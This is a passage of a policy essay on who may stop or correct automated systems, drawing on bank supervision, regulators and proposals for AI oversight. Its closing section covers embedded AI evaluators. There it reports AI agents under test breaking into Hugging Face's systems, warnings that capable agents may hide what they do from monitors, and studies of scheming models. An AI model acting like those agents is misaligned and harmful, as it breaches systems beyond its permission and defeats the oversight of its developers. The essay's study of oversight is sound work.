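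The FTC can also cancel its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order that had barred the company Rytr from offering a tool for writing customer reviews, after the Trump administration called for a review of orders that might burden AI. The cancellation shows that people who rely on the FTC to control a system have no immunity against a change of policy, although the Rytr order didn't involve deleting a model.

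The July amendment gave the EU's AI Office new powers over AI within very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order an operator to comply within a set period. Operators that disobey can face penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office can't enforce the postponed high-risk duties until December 2027, but it can act on rules already in force, including the bans.

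An observer can't issue any of these orders, but may be able to start the process. In America, any interested person can ask NHTSA for a hearing on whether a manufacturer has met its duty to remedy a defect. The AI Office can act on a complaint, and if a national authority makes a reasoned request, the office must tell it within four months whether it intends to act.

### Demanding a correction and choosing one

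Operators still have a large say in the remedy even when a public body compels them to act. Before the AI Office finds that an operator has broken the rules, it must explain which measures it is considering or thinks the operator should take. The operator can propose commitments, which the office may make binding or reject. If the office finds a breach, it can order the operator to take the necessary measures, and the operator must report which ones it intends to take.

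These arrangements separate the right to demand a correction from the right to choose it. The first is a claim that the operator fix the fault, and it is most useful when someone also has the power to reject a fix that doesn't work. The second is a power to decide how the system will work from then on, which includes some power over its goals.

Monitors have a much better case for the right to demand that a fault be fixed. The evaluator who discovered the address fault can check whether it has gone by running the same ten thousand invented claims through the revised program. She doesn't need to know whether the agency should spend more on staff or accept more fraud. If the agency chooses the remedy, it remains answerable for the result and can't blame her design when something else breaks.

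An operator may abuse this freedom by choosing the cheapest remedy that looks like a correction. The Tesla recall illustrates this danger, because drivers could switch off part of a remedy meant to keep them attentive. To reduce the danger, the parties can agree on the test before the operator designs the remedy and have someone other than the operator run the test, as the Justice Department and Meta did.

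But choosing the test partly determines the policy. Whoever decided that 91.7% of advertisements was enough also decided how much disparity to tolerate in the rest. Because the two rights can never be entirely separate, the evaluator should run the test but shouldn't set the pass mark alone. The agency's board or a minister should set it after hearing from claimants.

Sometimes the right to choose a remedy should pass to someone other than the operator. If the law leaves only one acceptable remedy, a court can order it. Robodebt's income averaging couldn't lawfully support a debt on its own, and no adjustment to the averaging would have changed that. An operator whose first two remedies failed the test also has a weaker case for choosing a third. Under American law, for example, NHTSA can order a vehicle manufacturer that hasn't met its duty to remedy a defect to take specified action.

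### Interventions that expire

An operator can let people change how the system behaves for a limited time, which goes further than correcting one case but stops short of redesigning the system. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes building systems to allow occasional interventions of this kind. These interventions always end after a set time or event, and the automated process then resumes, so nobody has to remember to switch it back.

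One of Herrmann's examples is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees a group of small children approaching, she can halt the car until they have passed. If it is about to roll over the roots of a tree, she can steer it herself for a moment or tell it to turn earlier this time. The next time she parks, the car will behave as it did before.

Another example is a factory where an AI system warns that a pump is about to fail. The operator can ignore the warning, with a spare pump ready, to see whether the pump fails. She can also raise the threshold of pressure variation that triggers a warning, then check whether the system would still have caught past failures. Such tests help with the hardest part of a redesign, knowing whether a proposed change works. The benefit agency could let the duty officer try a different rule on last year's claims without affecting anyone's payments.

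Herrmann's classification also includes temporary rule changes for certain types of future case. Even a change that expires within a week is not an ordinary override, because a family can lose its payment while the change is in force. The duty officer should need approval from someone with authority over the rule, however short the change.

People who seldom intervene may not be ready when they have to. Herrmann expects users to monitor a system only on particular occasions, and does not want them to watch it in detail or distrust it all the time. Somebody or something has to alert them when those occasions arise. The EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to detect situations they can't handle, so the duty officer might get no alert on a night when she needs to intervene. Random spot checks would help, because they don't depend on the program detecting its own faults.

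Herrmann also holds that an operator should replace or reconfigure a system if people routinely have to intervene in it. The agency could make this a requirement by counting overrides made for the same reason. If the duty officer releases twenty payments in a month because the families have only moved house, the agency would have to review how the program treats changes of address, publish its decision and test any new rule on those twenty cases.

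## What makes a monitor's authority legitimate

A monitor has authority only if someone grants it, but a grant alone doesn't make that authority legitimate. The person granting it must be entitled to do so, and the monitor must use it under conditions that the people affected can reasonably accept. Suppose the head of operations at the benefit agency gives the stop control to her brother-in-law, who knows nothing about benefits. The agency's rules might oblige the technicians to obey him, but families and taxpayers could fairly object.

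### Three sources of authority

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two models of who may hold the powerful to account. The delegation model gives that right to those who entrusted them with power, and the participation model gives it to those affected by their actions. People who argue about the World Bank often use different models without noticing. Its officials think they are accountable because they answer to the governments that created the bank, while campaigners disagree because the officials don't answer to the poor people who live with its projects.

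People can delegate authority to an agent or a trustee. An agent, such as an ordinary employee, is supposed to do what the principal wants, while a trustee has discretion and may have to defy the people who made the appointment. Judges are trustees, since a judge who bent the law to please the president who appointed her would be failing in her duties.

For monitors, the two models yield three possible sources of authority, because either the operator or the law can do the delegating.

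| Source | Whom it suits | Who can take the authority away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation by the operator | Duty officers, internal auditors, evaluators on contract | The operator | The operator can remove a monitor who becomes inconvenient |
| Delegation by law | Mine inspectors, bank supervisors | The legislature | It takes time to create and depends on politics |
| The claim of those affected | Claimants and others whose cases the system decides | Nobody, while the system still affects them | It usually covers only their own case |

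Authority delegated by the operator is enough when the operator would want the monitor to act. The benefit agency doesn't want to suspend eligible families by mistake, so it has good reason to let the duty officer pause the program. But if the agency wants to keep a profitable or popular fault, it can cancel her permission. A monitor who may have to act against the operator's wishes therefore needs authority from the law, or at least from someone above the operator's managers.

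The people affected have an important claim, but it is hard to limit. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. The claimant's stake entitles her to a fresh decision on her own payment and a say in how the agency sets its rules, but not to stop the whole program, which also affects taxpayers and thousands of other families.

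### Acting for people who can't act themselves

The journalist has none of these three sources of authority, but he may be the only person pressing the families' case. People with a strong claim against an organisation are often too poor, isolated or easily replaced to impose consequences on it. In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), Rubenstein proposes a second-best arrangement called surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts in their place.

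Dania (2021) explains in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* that a surrogate can help to set the standards, gather information about whether the organisation meets them, or impose consequences if it doesn't. For example, a journalist gathers information, and a donor who cuts off a charity for treating aid recipients badly imposes a consequence. Rubenstein would judge surrogates by how closely they did what the people they act for would have done with the same power.

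She thinks surrogate accountability is usually inferior to ordinary accountability. The aid recipients didn't appoint the donor and can't punish it for getting their interests wrong. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, in *Accountability-by-Proxy in Transnational Non-State Governance*, studied labour-rights schemes in which consumers and activists hold decision-makers to account on behalf of workers in poorer countries, but some of the schemes' policies appeared to be unwelcome to the workers.

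In a later article, *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Rubenstein argues that people should judge international campaign groups mainly by whether they misuse their power, and less by whether they represent anyone well. One of her cases is a 2010 American law requiring companies to show that their minerals had not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped write it. Critics warned that mining companies would leave and tens of thousands of Congolese miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, although Enough disagrees.

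Her other case is a 2011 report on Ghana's public health insurance by Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations. The insurance authority's figures implied that the scheme covered 62% of the population, but the report argued that the true figure could be as low as 18%. The authority attacked the report, then changed its counting method and arrived at a much lower estimate. Rubenstein doesn't present either case as typical, but she thinks Oxfam behaved more democratically and justly than the minerals campaigners.

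The two cases also differ in what the outsiders controlled. Oxfam and its partners wanted Ghana to replace the whole scheme, but they could only publish evidence, and the authority chose its own correction. The minerals campaigners wrote the rule. If they misjudged its effects, the miners suffered the consequences and had no way to remove the campaigners. A surrogate therefore has a much stronger claim to receive information and be heard than to redesign the system.

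### How bank supervisors escalate

Unlike the journalist, bank supervisors have legal access to a bank's confidential records and the power to make it change, although its managers still run it. Their powers increase in severity. An American supervisor can start with a question or a spoken observation, then issue a written finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a more urgent version that requires immediate action. She can also lower the bank's rating. The next steps are an informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding that commits the bank to fixing problems, and then a formal order. In the most serious cases, supervisors can restrict what a bank does or take away its licence.

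Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the general theory of such ladders in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator begins with dialogue and moves to stronger measures if dialogue fails. In *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper about control over advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this theory that the lower steps work only if people believe the regulator will climb to the higher ones.

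Suppose a repair would cost a bank $10 million, and an order forcing the repair would cost it $50 million in all. The bank expects to save money by ignoring a warning if it thinks the chance of an order is below 20%. If the supervisor has issued thirty warnings and no orders, the bank may reasonably think the chance is lower than that.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and most of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

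The following month the Federal Reserve (2023), America's central bank and Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Fifteen of them dated from 2021 or earlier, according to the list in the review's chapter on supervision.

The supervisors had considered lowering the bank's governance rating in late 2021, but decided they lacked enough support because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They lowered it in August 2022, which created a presumption in favour of an informal enforcement action. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, supervisors and lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and the state regulator were all involved in drafting that action, a memorandum of understanding. It was still a draft after more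 than seven months, and the bank failed before receiving it.

Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, gather more evidence and demonstrate due process. No formal policy required this. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervision had been "too deliberative" and too dependent on consensus.

Faster enforcement might not have saved the bank. About half of the open findings concerned technology, data and outside suppliers, which had little to do with the run. Only one, issued in November 2022, dealt with how the bank modelled interest-rate risk. Six others, from November 2021, concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. But the Federal Reserve thought better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it. The supervisors did not use their power in time, and they also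 underestimated the main danger.

Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in the same month. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening too. Taking away a large bank's licence could cause the collapse that the supervisor wants to prevent. A bank that knows this may not take the threat seriously, so a ladder also needs strong steps below the top that a supervisor can use without causing a collapse.

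### Competence and independence

Competence doesn't give a monitor authority, but an incompetent monitor may stop a sound system or miss a serious fault. While Silicon Valley Bank was growing, its examiners generally came from a pool that handled small and regional banks. They relied on a standard measure of stable funding that excluded certain large deposits but counted the bank's ordinary uninsured accounts as stable, and those accounts turned out to be very unstable.

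Requiring monitors to be competent narrows the choice, because the people who understand a complicated system best have often worked for its operator or hope to. The requirement also tends to exclude claimants, who may know more than any expert about how a suspended payment affects a family. The benefit agency could require technical competence of whoever pauses the program and still give claimants seats on the board that reviews the pauses.

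Independence helps keep a monitor from going easy on the organisation that employs her. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved accounts that proved false. Pay is only one source of pressure. NASA has a separate team check software that could endanger astronauts, and gives that team its own managers and budget. The best way to judge the independence of a monitor with power over an operator is to ask who appointed her and who can dismiss her.

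The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning against letting a manufacturer check its own work. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking on the new aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the case as proof that someone else must do the checking, but that conclusion is too strong. The crashes had several causes, and a manufacturer's engineers know an aircraft better than most officials do. Their knowledge is a good reason to use their tests, but the regulator should decide which safety-critical results to accept and repeat some tests itself.

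Independence also has drawbacks. An outsider takes longer to learn how a system works, depends on the operator for access and may repeat work already done. Nor does independence ensure that a monitor will act decisively. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated even though the bank could neither hire nor fire them.

### Scope, reasons and appeal

A limit on scope prevents a monitor from gradually becoming the manager. If the duty officer may pause the benefit program only when it appears to be making errors, she can't use the pause to bargain for a more generous policy. But any limit leaves some cases just outside the monitor's authority. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Senior officials had also worried that staff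 would apply large-bank standards early, so staff avoided doing so.

American regulators have since narrowed bank supervision further. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the legal grounds for enforcement. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve didn't join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine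 "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

The OCC (2026) wants examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports that change, since so many of the supervisors' findings about the bank had little to do with the run. But its weak board and poor risk management were process problems before they led to losses, and a supervisor who has to show likely financial harm before acting may have to wait until the problems are more expensive to fix.

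Publishing the reasons for stopping a system makes it harder to act out of spite or favouritism, and lets other people learn from the decision. But in banking, publishing a supervisor's worries could start a run. The Federal Reserve kept its findings on Silicon Valley Bank confidential while the bank was open and released more than two dozen documents after it failed. Secrecy protected the bank, but it also kept customers and investors from adding to the pressure on it to fix its problems. A monitor can publish a short statement immediately when that is safe, give the full evidence to a reviewer, and set a date for releasing the rest.

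An appeal protects the operator against a mistaken order, but it causes delay if it must be heard before the order takes effect. Concern with due process also delayed action at Silicon Valley Bank, even without a formal appeal. American mine law avoids this delay by keeping an inspector's order in force while the operator challenges it. This works for a pause, but the case for a hearing beforehand is stronger when an intervention is harder to reverse. A bank that is closed and later wins its appeal, for example, will already have lost its customers.

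### Reviewing what a monitor didn't do

Review can discourage reckless stops, but a reviewer with poor information may do harm. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson show that even a fully rational but imperfectly informed principal will sometimes reward an agent's bad actions over good ones. Suppose the benefit agency's board hears about every needless pause but never about the nights when the duty officer let a faulty program run. It will criticise a careful officer and promote one who never pauses the program.

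The board therefore has to review failures to intervene as well. These are harder to find, because letting a system run leaves no event to investigate until something breaks. For example, the review of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors came after the bank failed.

Random sampling would find some of these failures earlier. If the duty officer wrongly lets the program run on 5% of nights, an auditor who examines 50 nights chosen at random has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one of those errors in his sample. He would have to judge her by what she could have seen at the time, and each review would take staff away from current cases. But the agency would learn about her misses before the families' complaints accumulated, and she would know that she might also have to explain a decision not to intervene.

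### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues combine many of these conditions in a proposal for companies that build the most advanced AI. They define control as an effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action in time to change the outcome. Identifiable people or institutions must hold this capacity and be accountable if they fail to use it when they should. By this definition, an evaluator who can only warn and publish has no control, and neither does a supervisor whose order arrives after the bank has closed.

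The paper asks every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or deploys such systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is answerable for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsider reviews that decision, and what power does the outsider have to act on an objection?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems are producing new ones too quickly for people to review?

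An adequate answer from any operator must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop control that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An operator that has never tested its stop control may say so instead. The benefit agency could name its head of operations, but it would have to admit that nobody had ever pressed the stop control on a working night.

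The paper also proposes an independent supervisor inside each AI company. The companies would pay for the supervisors through a common fund, so that no company could cut off its own supervisor's funding. A supervisor would raise a concern first with a named senior person, then with the company's board, then with an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could block a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. Anyone with this blocking power would not report to the chief executive.

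Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor's authority begin with a contract, as a delegation by the operator. Their precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed, before statute took over the task. They concede that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. In Hohfeld's terms, the supervisor would have a power but no secure immunity against losing it, so they think lasting supervision will need a law.

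The proposal leaves much of the rulebook for later, including what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, but it lists some rules the rulebook should contain. Only the outside body could extend a short emergency stop, and the company would have a right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would record every override and every decision not to act. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and wait before taking a job with the company.

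The paper's evidence is mostly analogy. An appendix lists fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the flight recorder, but the authors say these are illustrations and don't show that the same arrangements would work for AI. The authors also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. That interest is a reason to look harder at their claim, made without data, that companies with better decision records will be able to deploy AI faster and win customers. Their argument that a warning needs a credible power behind it doesn't depend on that interest, and the experience of bank supervision supports it.

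### Capture, vetoes and politics

A sceptic could reply that a monitor with real power is a more attractive target for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the organisation it regulates. A company may ignore a supervisor who can only publish a report, but if she can block a product, it has a reason to befriend her, offer her a future job or flood her with information that favours its case. Fixed terms and waiting periods reduce these temptations, but they also discourage experts from taking the post. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no rule can make a supervisor fully independent, because she will always rely on the company for access.

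Giving too many people the power to stop a system can also paralyse it. *Who Can Say No?* praises the rocket launch, where a single "no-go" holds the countdown. That works because a launch can usually wait and each station checks its own equipment. A benefit payment can't wait as easily, and ten officers with overlapping jobs would raise many false alarms.

At Silicon Valley Bank, too many people on the supervisors' side could veto a decision. If four offices must approve a memorandum and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting a given draft, all four will accept it only about 66% of the time, and every rejection means another draft. Grant and Keohane distinguish checks and balances, which require several parties to agree before a decision takes effect, from accountability, which comes afterwards. Accountability is usually better for an intervention that is easy to reverse. One supervisor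 could issue a short order alone, and the other offices could review it while it was in force.

Political pressure is harder to keep out. A new minister who dislikes the benefit program might encourage a regulator to find a fault in it, or a regulator might spare a program the minister likes. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that pressure to hold back can work without explicit instruction. A monitor with a long, secure term can resist such pressure, but voters then have less influence over someone who may affect their money or safety.

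The trustee model gives a reasonable division of labour. Elected politicians set the grounds for stopping a system in advance, and the monitor decides whether a particular system meets them. A minister who wants to end a program because it is too harsh should change the policy openly and answer for it in parliament. Published reasons help reveal abuse because people can compare the case with others and ask whether the monitor would have stopped the same program under a different government.

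### Who watches the monitor

If every monitor needs a monitor, the chain either goes on forever or ends with someone nobody checks. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is no last checker, "only the next one". On that view, no monitor's authority would be legitimate if legitimacy required a perfect last checker.

A supervisor can answer to a court for staying within the law, to a legislature for her budget and to the public for her reasons, so accountability doesn't have to run in a single chain. Grant and Keohane describe seven such mechanisms in world politics, including courts, funders, peers and public reputation. Each is incomplete, but they don't all fail in the same way. How much oversight the last person in a chain needs also depends on how much damage she can do. A monitor who can only pause a program until morning needs less oversight than one who can rewrite it.

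A second checker adds little if she shares responsibility for the first one's decisions. Federal Reserve Board staff helped supervise large banks and also rated the San Francisco supervisors' performance. In 2022, the year before Silicon Valley Bank failed, they rated San Francisco's large-bank programme "Strong". The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that examiners should have looked much more closely at the effect of rising interest rates on the bank's securities (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The benefit agency could make the same mistake by having its auditor help write the scoring rule and then audit it.

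## Outside evaluators and regulators of the most capable AI

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. The evaluators see far more than the public does but have no authority to stop anything. An incident at OpenAI that summer created much of the demand for such evaluators.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's engineers had noticed odd network traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signs called for a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

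OpenAI ran both the agents and the tests in May and had all the authority it needed to halt them on any day, but it didn't understand what its engineers were looking at. Slight evidence would have justified a pause, because stopping an internal test delays research but takes nothing away from customers.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created, published a brief on the incident. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that monitoring and response had failed, as well as basic security. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) adds that more capable agents may be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. If so, outsiders will need deeper access just to notice a fault.

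OpenAI let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigate. METR sent two employees and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a fuller set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

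OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, though they stated that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access they eventually got. Evaluators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to be, and the investigators acknowledged weighing, as they drafted and edited, the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

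The report still laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety in the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Within weeks, the heads of the leading companies promised evaluators permanent access.

### The September pledges

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The new idea was to embed evaluators in AI companies so that they could observe models during training and talk to staff.

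On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic as a first step, and wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators similar access, and the company endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later.

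On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic would pay Faculty directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

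The same day, more than 100 researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions in a public letter. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also said an evaluator shouldn't be owned by an AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on the findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Even if Faculty's fee doesn't depend on its findings, a client that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator the next year.

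On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It left open how the reviews should work, gave evaluators no enforceable claims, and gave the government no new power.

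### The terms that evaluators got

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it usually redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major cuts.

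METR got the best terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

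This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a research lab, will assess models with the help of documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

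The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thought that Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team and choose which employees the team talks to.

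| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | METR, from donations | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Anthropic | Still under discussion in October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
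| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, within agreed limits | METR, from donations | OpenAI's usual practice: it redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose major cuts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | Unclear | OpenAI's usual practice |
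| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models | Unclear | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

None of the announced terms includes a power to stop a training run or a release.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety alert went unread for a week. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits the conclusions.

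Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an institution that can issue an order in response to a finding, whereas METR can only publish. A bank also can't ask its examiners to leave.

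In Hohfeld's terms, METR has a liberty to publish and, while the agreement lasts, a claim to access. It has no power over Anthropic's models and no evident immunity against Anthropic ending the arrangement. Governments that test by agreement can be in much the same position. For example, Anthropic has withheld a model from pre-release testing in the UK.

### Trade secrets, safety and weak tests

The companies' main worry is trade secrets. Anthropic says it withholds model architecture because an evaluator who works at one company may soon work at its rival. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

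Evaluators answer that they can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. The team at Anthropic is also sealed off from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Apollo Research's *Our norms* commits it to showing sensitive information to as few people as practical.

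The worry has some basis, though. In August, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and holds secrets from several of the world's most valuable companies, which makes it an obvious target.

Questions of secrecy are hardest to settle when the withheld information is also the evidence. On 5 November, METR published an analysis of the pace of Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to the conclusions about risk.

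Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In an explanation reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

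That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator who is bound to secrecy. No American regulator had the job of reading them, so METR's readers had to trust its summary. In the pilot study earlier in the year, by contrast, METR could assure readers that the companies had cut nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for what to do as its models become more dangerous, and one of its thresholds concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Cotra judged that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view of whether it had. Outsiders can argue about whether Anthropic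 has reached the threshold, but the company wrote it and applies it.

The companies and the evaluators agree that the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings they come from. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks the problem grows as researchers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into this problem at OpenAI, and Greenblatt later conceded that nobody had good methods for understanding many agents acting together.

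Weak tests are a reason not to let an evaluator demand a redesign or permanently block a model. They are much less of a reason to stop it from ordering a short pause, which can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Weak tests also weaken the company's case for going ahead, because its own assurances rely on the same science.

Outside evaluators' evidence is weak partly because their access is limited. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to reveal scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. It wants outsiders to examine the training process as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. A company that gives evaluators only the finished model and then objects that their evidence is weak is partly responsible for that weakness.

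Evaluators' finances raise doubts about their own independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But it acknowledges that the companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they meter usage. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Other evaluators do take fees, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether they would stop getting business after an unfavourable report.

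### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from staff, so it matters what can happen to staff who talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

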